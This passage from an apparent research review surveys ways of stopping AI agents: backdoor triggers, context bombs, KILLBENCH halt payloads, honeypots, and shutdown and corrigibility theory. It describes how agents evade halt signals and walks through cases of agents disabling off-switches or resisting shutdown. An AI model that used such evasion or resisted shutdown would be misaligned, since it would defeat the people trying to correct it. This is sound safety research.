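An agent's owner, or an agent able to retrain itself, might also remove a trigger deliberately. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a trigger can sometimes be removed even if nobody can detect it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 12 and 30 reliably without knowing which inputs fail, you can pick a random number, say 55, and use the program to compute 12 + 55 = 67 and 30 − 55 = 75 (after adding 100). You then use it to add 67 and 75, which gives 42. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

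The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. The defender asks the model about random inputs that lie on a line with the suspicious one, and works out the answer from those instead of using its answer for the suspicious input itself. The attacker's trigger almost certainly won't affect the result, because the random inputs are very unlikely to contain it. The paper extends this to polynomials and to some simpler kinds of yes-or-no rule, such as shallow decision trees. All the proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern of this kind, and nobody knows of such a pattern for what an agent should do after reading a web page.

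A more practical method has no such proof. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known trigger in a model that already had an unknown one, then trained the model to continue its task when the known trigger appeared. Planting the second trigger erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The training then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity, but the trigger no longer produced the harmful action.

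These experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and triggers that nobody had hardened against removal, but they suggest that hiding a trigger isn't enough to protect it. Aaronson proposes looking for a backdoor that a model could remove only by losing useful abilities. He regards even the precise definition of such a backdoor as an open problem.

### What planting adds

A planted trigger can be much more reliable than an input that someone has to discover. Developers who plant it at the end of training can measure before release how often the model obeys it, and accidental activation is avoidable. Zhan and colleagues' models never gave the planted response in 100 tests without the trigger. Later training by someone else can undo much of this reliability. If a trigger works 76% of the time, the chance that it stops all of 20 independent copies is about 0.4%.

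Developers also have to plant the trigger before they know which agent will become dangerous. They can usually switch off an agent that runs on their own computers, so the trigger is most useful after somebody steals the weights or the agent copies itself elsewhere. If an agent's developers never planted a trigger, anyone trying to stop it with an input has to look for refusals that weren't planted as stop signals.

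Training a model to stop on a signal doesn't help deliver the signal, either. If the signal reaches only half of the escaped copies, the other half will keep running even if every copy that receives it stops.

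## Inputs that make deployed agents refuse, stop or stall

Developers often build agents to stop when something looks unsafe. A driverless car stops if its software can't find a safe way forward, and a language model refuses a request that appears dangerous. An outsider may be able to halt these agents by creating those conditions, without planting a trigger or finding a flaw in their reasoning.

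### Traffic cones and dark traffic lights

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco showed that they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that turned on its flashing orange lights and stayed where it was. The activists expected it to stay there until someone removed the cone. They had done this dozens of times to Waymo and Cruise cars. Neither company answered questions about why it worked.

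Cruise said the cones had little impact on its fleet, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). This is plausible, because somebody had to carry a cone to every car, and Cruise ran up to 300 cars at night and Waymo about 100 at a time. Cones seem to have stopped cars reliably, although nobody published a rate, but placing them was slow. Each cone stopped only the car it sat on, so people could choose which cars to stop.

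*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) had already named this kind of attack semantic denial of service. The attacker pushes the driving software into an overly cautious decision, so the car completes its trip badly or never arrives. The paper's reasoning was that companies would make their software as cautious as possible to avoid accidents. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain rarely hits anyone, but an attacker can easily cause that uncertainty.

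In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic signals. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

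The power cut was not intended as an attack, but it affected many cars at once, whereas a cone affects only one. Each request was a sensible precaution, and Waymo says the system had coped with smaller outages. Waymo has since started giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. A second blackout would probably stop fewer of them.

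### A test string that stopped Claude

A language-model agent can refuse because the model writes that it won't continue, or because a classifier, a separate program that watches for dangerous content, cuts the model off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that after a classifier cuts off one of Claude's responses, the refusals continue until the developer removes the text that caused the refusal or clears the conversation. A single document that triggers the classifier can therefore block every later step while it remains in the agent's history.

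Anthropic also published a test string that always caused a refusal of this kind, so developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that anyone who could get the string into an agent's input could use it to halt the agent. The string could be placed in a support ticket, a log file or a web page.

Wikipedia editors tried this in March 2026 on TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that was writing articles against the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that an editor posted the string on the agent's talk page and the agent fell silent. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, says that every scheduled session failed when it fetched the page. Finding the cause took 12 hours because there was no error message. An early attempt to fix the problem by taking Wikipedia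 off the agent's list of goals didn't help. The operator eventually cleared the agent's history and added code that replaced the string before the model could read it.

When another editor posted the string about a week later, the agent kept working and complained of harassment. Gizmodo reported that the kill switch didn't work, which fits the second attempt but apparently not the first. According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed its system by May 2026 so that the string no longer had this effect on any Claude model.

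The string was extremely reliable because it triggered a fixed rule and didn't depend on persuading the model. But it was always the same, so anyone who knew about it could easily filter it out.

A forced stop can also help someone evade an automated check. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of a program that uses a model to assess documents. If a document contains the string, the run ends before the checks, and the record can look like a normal completion. Olejnik recommends marking such a run as incomplete and repeating the assessment another way.

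Refusals also stop fewer agents if another model takes over. Anthropic advises developers to retry a refused request on a different Claude model, and Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 would fall back to Opus 4.8. An input can then stop the agent only if both models refuse it.

### Context bombs

A defender could use any text that triggers an intruding agent's safeguards, not only an official test string. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tests this as a way to stop AI hackers. Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alarm when somebody reads them. A context bomb is a short text, hidden in a decoy, about a subject that makes the model or its provider refuse to continue.

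The researchers gave five models a low-privilege login to an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. They told the models to explore the account fully and do as much as they could without destroying anything. Of the 152 runs, some used a clean account and the others used the same account plus one decoy secret that contained a context bomb.

| Result | Clean account | With a context bomb |
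|---|---|---|
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Completed any route of attack | 91% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of clean runs and in none with a context bomb. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each condition. No successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%, so this is strong evidence that context bombs have a large effect, but not that they always work. Kimi K2.6, the least affected model, still completed at least one route in 22% of runs with a context bomb, down from 80% in clean runs.

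Text about dangerous biology stopped Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text about politically sensitive subjects in China worked best on Chinese models that Tracebit reached through Chinese providers. In an example from Tracebit, DeepSeek's service ends the run with a content warning. If the provider's filter stops the agent, rather than the model itself, an attacker may avoid the problem by running the same model on their own computers.

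Finding text that worked took many attempts. A string that causes a refusal on its own usually fails in the middle of an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Tracebit automatically tried candidates on agents doing routine work in a small simulated account, and used only the best ones in the full test.

The agent also had to find the decoy. Tracebit explains that the most serious attacks fell the most because they require the agent to explore widely, which nearly always leads it to the decoy. Some agents completed a minor attack before they reached it. An attacker who already knew where the valuable data was might never read the decoy.

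Placement is also supposed to make the bombs selective. An intruder is likely to read every secret in an account, while a company's own agent usually needs only one. This argument is reasonable, but Tracebit reports no test with harmless agents.

The study has two other gaps. The clean account contained no decoys, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of adding a decoy. Tracebit also left out "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, expects more attackers to run models without safeguards on their own machines, where context bombs won't work. One reader of that post predicted that attackers would notice their agents stopping, check the logs and add a filter. TomWikiAssist's operator had done that a few months earlier.

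Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, since it now offers context bombs to its customers. But it acknowledges that the bombs won't completely stop AI attackers and that attackers will adapt.

### Harmless requests that a safeguard blocks

Text can set off a safeguard without mentioning anything clearly dangerous, unlike a context bomb, which is alarming to read. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) attacked Llama Guard 3, a model that only labels conversations safe or unsafe. Their program starts with an openly harmful prompt and repeatedly replaces or deletes pieces of it, scoring each version on how strongly it makes the guard output "unsafe", how short it is, and how little it resembles the original. The program produced about 30 characters of seemingly harmless text that made the guard block more than 97% of ordinary requests, such as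 those for help with programming or maths.

This version of the attack needs the guard's weights, which are public for Llama Guard, and a way to insert text into the user's requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that an attacker could tamper with the template that a program uses to format those requests. An agent might be easier to reach, because it collects text from strangers. If an operator checks each web page with a public guard model, an attacker could test pages against a private copy until the guard flagged one. That page would halt the agent if the operator's software ended the whole task, but if the software only discarded the page, the agent could carry on.

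### KILLBENCH

The context bomb study tested one kind of text in one cloud account. KILLBENCH, from Lee and colleagues, compares four kinds of payload (the text meant to stop the agent) on agents that browse the web. The 2026 version has 550 malicious tasks, such as collecting personal data, writing divisive political comments or looking for weaknesses in a website. Each task uses one of ten known methods for getting around a model's refusals. The payload is always on a page that the agent reads.

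The first payload is a handwritten instruction that imitates a message from the agent's developer and orders the agent to stop. The second is a legal notice warning the agent that it is breaking the law. The third is a meaningless string calculated from the weights of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

A program called AutoGuard writes the fourth payload. One language model proposes a text, an agent attempts a malicious task that exposes it to the text, and another model checks whether the text stopped the agent. The program collects 100 texts that have worked at least once, tests them on a group of models with all ten methods of getting round refusals, and keeps the text with the best overall score. Stopping a difficult case counts for more. AutoGuard's text tends to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate, whereas the handwritten payload gives an order. None of the models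 in the final test were used in this search, so AutoGuard's results already include the difficulty of transferring to an unfamiliar model.

The conditional halt rate measures how often the payload halts the agents that reach it, excluding those that refuse the malicious task before then. AutoGuard averages 47.1%, the handwritten instruction 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the calculated string 3.7%. The highest rate, 98.11%, is for AutoGuard against Grok 4.3 in an agent that also looks at images of the page.

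The averages hide large differences between the four kinds of agent that Lee and colleagues tested:

| Agent | Handwritten instruction | AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| Also sees images of the page | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| Told to ignore halt signals | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Uncensored model | 36.4% | 39.5% |

AutoGuard's average is higher only because it does better on the last two. A handwritten payload can work at least as well against an agent whose owner has taken no precautions.

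The conditional halt rate also depended on the model. Averaged over all four payloads, it was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% for Gemma 4 31B. This roughly matches how often the two models refuse without a payload, when GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the malicious tasks and Gemma completed 99.5%. But a model that seldom refuses its user may still obey an instruction on a web page. Grok 4.3 completed 92.7% of the tasks without a payload, yet the handwritten instruction halted it 89.4% of the time in the default agent.

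Some of the halts credited to AutoGuard may have had other causes. Depending on the model, the default agent mentioned the payload in 20 to 94% of those halts. A model can react to a payload without mentioning it, but it can also read the page and refuse for reasons unrelated to the payload. Each combination of model, agent and payload was run through the tasks only once, so small differences, such as 47.1% versus 46.3%, mean little.

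### Agents told to ignore the signal

The simplest defence against a payload is a sentence in the agent's instructions. When Lee and colleagues told agents to ignore halt signals in web pages, AutoGuard's average success rate fell from 56.8% to 16.4%. With Grok 4.3 in the default agent, AutoGuard halted 71.27% of all runs without the warning and still halted 31.07% with it. The operator of an attacking agent needs no technical skill to add the sentence, and can do so before the first payload is in use.

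The uncensored agent ran on a version of Qwen3.5 altered to remove its refusals. The legal notice halted it in only 0.16% of runs, compared with 73.45% for the default agent with GPT-5.2. The notice contains no instruction to stop, so it works only if the model tends to refuse to help break the law, and the alteration removed that tendency.

The handwritten instruction and AutoGuard halted the same agent in 36 to 39% of runs. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the alteration stops the model from refusing what its user asks but does not change how it treats text that it finds while working. The model may therefore still follow text that looks like an instruction from its developer. It can stop without objecting to the task if it mistakes the payload for a change of plan.

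The explanation fits the results, but it rests on one altered model, and the benchmark doesn't include the unaltered version. A context bomb, like the legal notice, depends on a refusal. The explanation therefore suggests that a bomb would probably fail on an uncensored model, a case Tracebit left out, unless the text around it also gave an order. Tracebit found that adding such orders often helped.

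None of these rates is high enough to reliably stop every agent in a group. If 20 copies of an agent each had an independent 98.11% chance of halting, the peak rate, the chance that all of them would halt is about 68%. At 82.76%, AutoGuard's rate for the default agent with GPT-5.2, that chance falls to about 2%.

A halt doesn't always prevent the harm, because the agent might copy the personal data before it stops. KILLBENCH doesn't record whether this happens.

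### From 80% to 47%

An earlier version of the research, *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent* (Lee and Park, December 2025), reported much better results, with AutoGuard succeeding more than 80% of the time across several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The two figures come from different tests. The earlier one used three kinds of malicious task on three websites that the researchers built, and AutoGuard developed its payload on examples of the same three tasks. The later one added five kinds of task that weren't used to develop the payload. The earlier test also assumed that the attacker used a model with its safeguards intact and didn't know about the payload, so it included no agent told to ignore halt signals. The difference between 80% and 47% is therefore weak evidence of whether models became harder to stop. AutoGuard still halted the two kinds of agent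 with no special resistance 57% and 70% of the time.

The more important change is that the 2026 version found a very large loss of performance for harmless agents, whereas Lee and Park had reported no significant loss in December 2025.

### What harmless agents lose

To measure selectivity, Lee and colleagues gave 250 harmless web tasks to GPT-5.2 and put the same payloads on the pages. Without a payload, the model completed 78.66% of the tasks.

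| Payload | Malicious runs halted | Harmless tasks completed | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction | 52.90% | 0.80% | 1.47 |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% | 1.13 |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% | 2.42 |
| Calculated string | 6.12% | 48.39% | 4.95 |

When a website uses AutoGuard, the share of harmless tasks completed falls from 78.66% to 22.00%, a drop of 56.66 percentage points, and 49.96% of malicious runs are halted. The website therefore loses about 1.13 percentage points of harmless tasks for every percentage point of malicious runs it stops (56.66 / 49.96).

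This makes the tradeoff look better than it would be on most websites, where harmless agents greatly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 1,000 harmless agents and 10 malicious ones visit a shop. Without a payload, about 787 of the harmless agents finish their customers' tasks. AutoGuard's payload reduces that to about 220, a loss of about 567 completed tasks, and halts about five of the malicious agents.

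The malicious column averages three kinds of agent, including the one told to ignore halt signals, so AutoGuard would stop a larger share of attackers who took no precautions than the average shows. Even if it stopped all ten attackers, the shop would still lose the 567 tasks.

The handwritten instruction stops nearly every agent that reads it, because an order to stop applies equally to harmful and harmless tasks. AutoGuard's text spares more harmless agents because they have less reason to treat their tasks as illegitimate, but evidently many still do. Of the four inputs, the calculated string interferes least with harmless tasks, but it still lowers success on them by 30 percentage points and stops almost no harmful agents.

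Lee and colleagues suggest limiting payloads to pages where an attack would do the most damage, such as account settings or bulk downloads. A shopper's agent that never opened those pages would be unaffected. Tracebit makes a similar argument about decoy secrets, that where they are placed largely determines which agents they affect. Lee and colleagues also propose, but haven't yet tried, rewarding AutoGuard for sparing harmless agents while it searches for a payload.

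### Loops and dead ends

An outsider who can't halt an agent may be able to neutralise it by giving it endless work. *Breaking Agents* (2024) used injected text to make agents repeat themselves. On simulated tasks, this raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4%, so the attack ruined about half of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed.

Attackers can also create loops through training. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes poisoned training data that makes a shopping agent click forever on a button that does nothing. Another attack in the survey trains a model to exceed its usual length limits, so each answer ties up the server for longer. Both attacks require access to the training data.

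Defenders can set similar traps in their own networks. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques against AI hackers, most of which don't inject instructions. It notes that language models tend to follow one lead to its end before trying another, so a long false trail can take up a lot of their time. The models also accept what they read in files and logs more readily than a person would, and they lose track of earlier steps as their memory fills up. One hacking tool, PentestGPT, keeps only its last five commands in its chat history, so an agent using it could follow a six-step loop back to the start with no record of having been there.

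Ayzenshteyn and colleagues protected all 11 of their test machines with these techniques. They assume that nobody steps in when an agent gets stuck, reasoning that an attack loses its speed advantage if a person has to watch it. That is fair for someone attacking thousands of networks at once, but less so for someone determined to get into one. The researchers observed these search habits in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so newer agents may not share them.

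*Optional Traps* (2026) describes Mantis, a 2024 system that sets up fake services and hides injected text in their replies. Its developers found it more than 95% effective at disrupting automated attacks. In a second mode, Mantis leads the attacking agent into compromising the attacker's computer. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) objects that most defenders couldn't use this mode because it can count as hacking back.

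### How much delay a trap buys

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) is the most recent large test. It covers 773 runs of up to two hours each, by seven models in a cloud account. Tracebit added nine kinds of trap, separately and together. It excluded runs that ended in a refusal, so the results measure how well deception works on agents that are willing to continue.

One trap consisted of encrypted files that the agent had to crack in stages. It increased GLM 5.3's average time to first success about eightfold, from 4.0 minutes to 31.2, but the model succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the trap.

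A fake security report had a much larger effect. It described real targets as decoys, and some agents believed it and gave up early. Without the added traps, four models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber) reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs. With only the report added, they did so in 2 of 40. Like Martin and colleagues' agent at the cliff, these agents never tested the warning, so they never learned that it was false.

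With all nine traps together, the same four models failed in all 40 runs, but GLM reached an objective in 2 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 and OpenAI's Astra in 8. Astra's runs took 81 minutes on average instead of 9, and cost $21.77 instead of $5.55. Astra's results are consistent with Tracebit's general finding that more capable models are harder to deceive.

Delay is still useful if someone is ready to respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in Tracebit's earlier research, the best models took their first critical action within 14 minutes on average, and ordinary decoys alerted defenders about 8 minutes before that. In the October test, agents reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs without the added traps and in none of the 70 runs with all nine. A defender who can revoke a stolen password in half an hour would gain a lot from the delay.

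The traps protect less well against an attacker who runs many copies of an agent, as Tracebit acknowledges. If each copy has a 20% chance of success, as GLM did with all nine traps, the chance that at least one of ten independent copies succeeds is 89%.

### Agents that suspect a trap

Newer decoys change while the agent is exploring them. *AgentTrap* (2026) adjusts a fake service's replies to what the agent has done so far, because a fixed decoy can't stay convincing over many steps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) lures attackers into an isolated copy of the real system. In its experiments with an attacker called ARTEX, every confirmed break-in happened in the copy, and the real targets stayed safe. To the agent, the attack appears to succeed, since it finds a weakness, exploits it and can report success. The agent resembles Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, except that somebody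 else has set up the delusion.

It can be hard to tell how much the deception itself contributes, because installing a decoy often comes with ordinary repairs, such as closing the hole the attacker would have used. *Optional Traps* notes that few studies include a comparison system with the same repairs and no deception, and adds one to separate the two effects.

Agents sometimes keep acting on traps that they say they have recognised, according to work by Prinos and colleagues cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. But an attacker can build an agent to avoid suspected traps. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) built an attacking agent that uses a decoy detector to decide whether to keep working on a machine or skip it. With a limited budget, this helped the agent spend its effort on real machines, but it could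 also give defenders a new way to turn the agent away. Tracebit's fake report worked by making real targets look like decoys, and an agent that skips whatever it suspects would presumably skip those targets too.

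## Whether an agent learns or plans to avoid what stops it

An attacking agent that skips suspected decoys does so because its builders gave it a decoy detector. An agent might also avoid whatever stops it without anyone intending this, either by learning from past interruptions or by foreseeing an interruption and planning around it.

### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, fetching looks less rewarding than it is, so the robot learns to stay inside. In the same way, an agent could learn to disable its off-switch.

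Their solution overrides the agent's actions instead of changing what it observes. The designer specifies when to interrupt the agent and what it does during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The designer also limits the probability that an interruption takes effect. This limit rises towards 1 over time but starts below 1, because an agent that always had to stop at the same place could never learn what lay beyond it. An agent is safely interruptible if it still ends up learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

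Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they update the estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

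Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount per step. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action in the new state. Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor or by a longer route that earns 7. Entering the corridor earns no immediate reward. From the middle of the corridor, going forward earns 10, turning back earns 0, and either move ends the run. In half of all runs, the operator forces the robot to turn back. There is no discounting, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot currently estimates that entering the corridor is worth 8.

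After an interrupted run, Q-learning raises this estimate to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, because going forward was still the best action available. Sarsa lowers it to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. A second interruption takes Sarsa's estimate to 6.48, and the robot starts to prefer the longer route. With enough experience of the corridor, Q-learning's estimate approaches 10 and Sarsa's settles around 5.

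Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by making it update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action it was forced to take. They also prove a weaker form of the result for an ideal agent that learns to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. AIXI doesn't qualify because it explores too little. They leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly.

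An agent trained this way can still learn to avoid interference from strangers. Orseau and Armstrong want it to be interruptible only in ways its designers specify, such as by a digitally signed message. If a stranger physically blocks the corridor in half of all runs, going forward is worth only 5 on average, and both algorithms learn to take the longer route. If the stranger instead puts up a stop sign that the robot happens to obey, both algorithms learn that obeying earns 0 and going forward earns 10, so the robot comes to ignore the sign. This protects an agent only if it keeps learning after it meets the input.

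### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted on a small grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. On the way, it must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the run ends at 100 steps. It can first detour to a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task, lists the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12.

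The direct route therefore scores 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it doesn't, an average of −29. The detour always scores 38, so an agent that only maximizes reward should press the button. The researchers also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that counts only uninterrupted runs, and on that score the direct route is better by 4.

Of the two agents trained, A2C, which learns from its own behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code, which made it learn from the action that actually happened when an interruption replaced the one it chose. Without that change, it would presumably have learned that the action it chose led to getting stuck.

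*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of these grids, without explaining the goal or the rules, and limited each run to 50 steps. On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored a near-perfect 41.27 for safety, while GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.92.

Neither score is good evidence of how the models treat interruptions. The Qwen model mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. When it got stuck, it concluded that it had picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini scored close to −50, the score for wandering the whole run, so it probably failed to find the goal. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other grids, so their work doesn't show whether a language model would learn to press the button.

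### Planning to keep running

An agent that can plan may avoid an interruption it has never experienced. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He includes self-protection among these drives. An agent can have this drive without fearing death, because being stopped would leave its goal unfinished. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off.

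This reason has a limited strength, because defences cost something. If an input has probability p of arriving and working, and would cost the agent L by its own score, a defence that always works is worth having when

p × L > c

where c is the cost of the defence. Suppose finishing the invoices is worth 100 to an agent, and there is a 3% chance that one of them contains text that would halt it. The expected loss is 3, so the agent should pay 1 for a filter but not 5. If the filter catches only half of such texts, it is worth at most 1.5.

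The agent can make this calculation only if it recognises the danger. KataGo estimated almost no risk while its ring was in danger. An attack that exploits a misjudgement can therefore work on an agent that would have defended against it had it recognised the threat. Once the agent knows about the attack, p rises and a defence becomes worthwhile, so it may correct the flaw, as Casper concedes.

How much an agent loses by being stopped also varies. An agent that has nearly finished its task, or expects another copy to complete it, loses little. A reward-seeking agent inside a delusion box can become a survival agent, which loses everything it values if stopped and so should go to much greater lengths to avoid it.

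### The off-switch game

Resisting shutdown isn't always the best plan for an agent that could do it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth either +2 or −3 to the human, with equal probability, and the human knows which. Acting immediately is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when it is worth 2 and stops it when it is worth −3, so deferring is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

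Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the action is worth +2, and otherwise expects −3, acting is worth 1.5 and deferring is worth 1.8. That advantage disappears if the human makes the wrong choice more than about one time in seven. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

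Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent with another source of the same information might disable its off-switch and consult that source before deciding. The argument for deferring also fails if the agent treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention only as interference.

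### Why a forged signal is different

The robot defers because the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which can also switch a robot off but gives it no information about whether the action is good. If good and bad actions are equally likely to be stopped, deferring amounts to choosing at random between acting and stopping, so on average it can't beat the better of those two options. A forged stop signal is like lightning in this respect, because the forger's decision to send it doesn't depend on whether the action is bad.

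Suppose the confident robot has 100 tasks, of which 90 are worth +2 and 10 are worth −3. Its owner sends a stop signal for each of the 10 bad tasks, and a vandal sends identical signals for 45 of the good ones. The robot receives 55 signals and can't tell them apart. Obeying them all forgoes 45 × 2 = 90 in useful work, while ignoring them all allows 10 × 3 = 30 in harm. The robot therefore does better to ignore every signal, including its owner's.

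A robot that can check who sent each signal avoids both losses, so checking is worth up to 30 / 55, or about 0.55, per signal. A robot that has this reason to obey its owner therefore also has a reason to check that the signal came from the owner.

A vandal who wants to stop the robot would do better to forge fewer than 15 signals, because a robot that can't tell forged signals from real ones should then obey them all. More than 15 forgeries can't stop the robot, but they can make it ignore its owner's signals too, which may be worse.

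### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The robot in the off-switch game obeys because it expects the human to know something it doesn't. Soares and colleagues want an agent that accepts correction even if its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates attempts to change it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. It must also preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

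Part of the difficulty is balancing the score for shutdown. Too high a score gives an agent a reason to get its button pressed, and too low a score gives it a reason to prevent this. Suppose normal work scores 10, shutdown scores 0 and the programmers have a 20% chance of pressing the button. The agent's expected score is 8. If it can disable the button in a way that lowers its score by 1, its expected score rises to 9, so it disables the button.

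One proposed remedy, utility indifference, adjusts the score for shutdown to equal the score the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. In the example, the agent then scores 10 whether or not someone presses the button, and disabling the button would lower its score to 9. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press.

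They also show that this goes wrong because, until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it never will be. If the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown command too. *Human Control* (2023) models an agent's decision to obey separately from whether the agent and any subagents actually shut down, so its model can represent a failure like this one.

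The agent may also press its own shutdown button to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10. The adjustment then makes shutdown worth 10 too, so building the arm seems to be worth 10, even though it doesn't affect the coin.

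An outsider could presumably stop an agent that is indifferent to being shut down easily, because the agent would have no more reason to keep a vandal away from the shutdown button than to keep its programmers away. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem by adding a shutdown instruction to each possible act, and requires that a robot instructed to shut down never try to block the shutdown. Unless the robot can also recognise a genuine instruction, this requirement will keep it from blocking a forged one.

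### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility. In the situations Thornley considers, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop it being pressed or try to get it pressed.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and does not care about tampering with the button in itself.

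An agent could escape this result if it didn't care whether it continued, but the second theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of a given length. There are six possible short lives and six long ones, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can always either rank two outcomes or call them equally good, each short life can tie with at most one long life. The agent therefore prefers one length of life over the other in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

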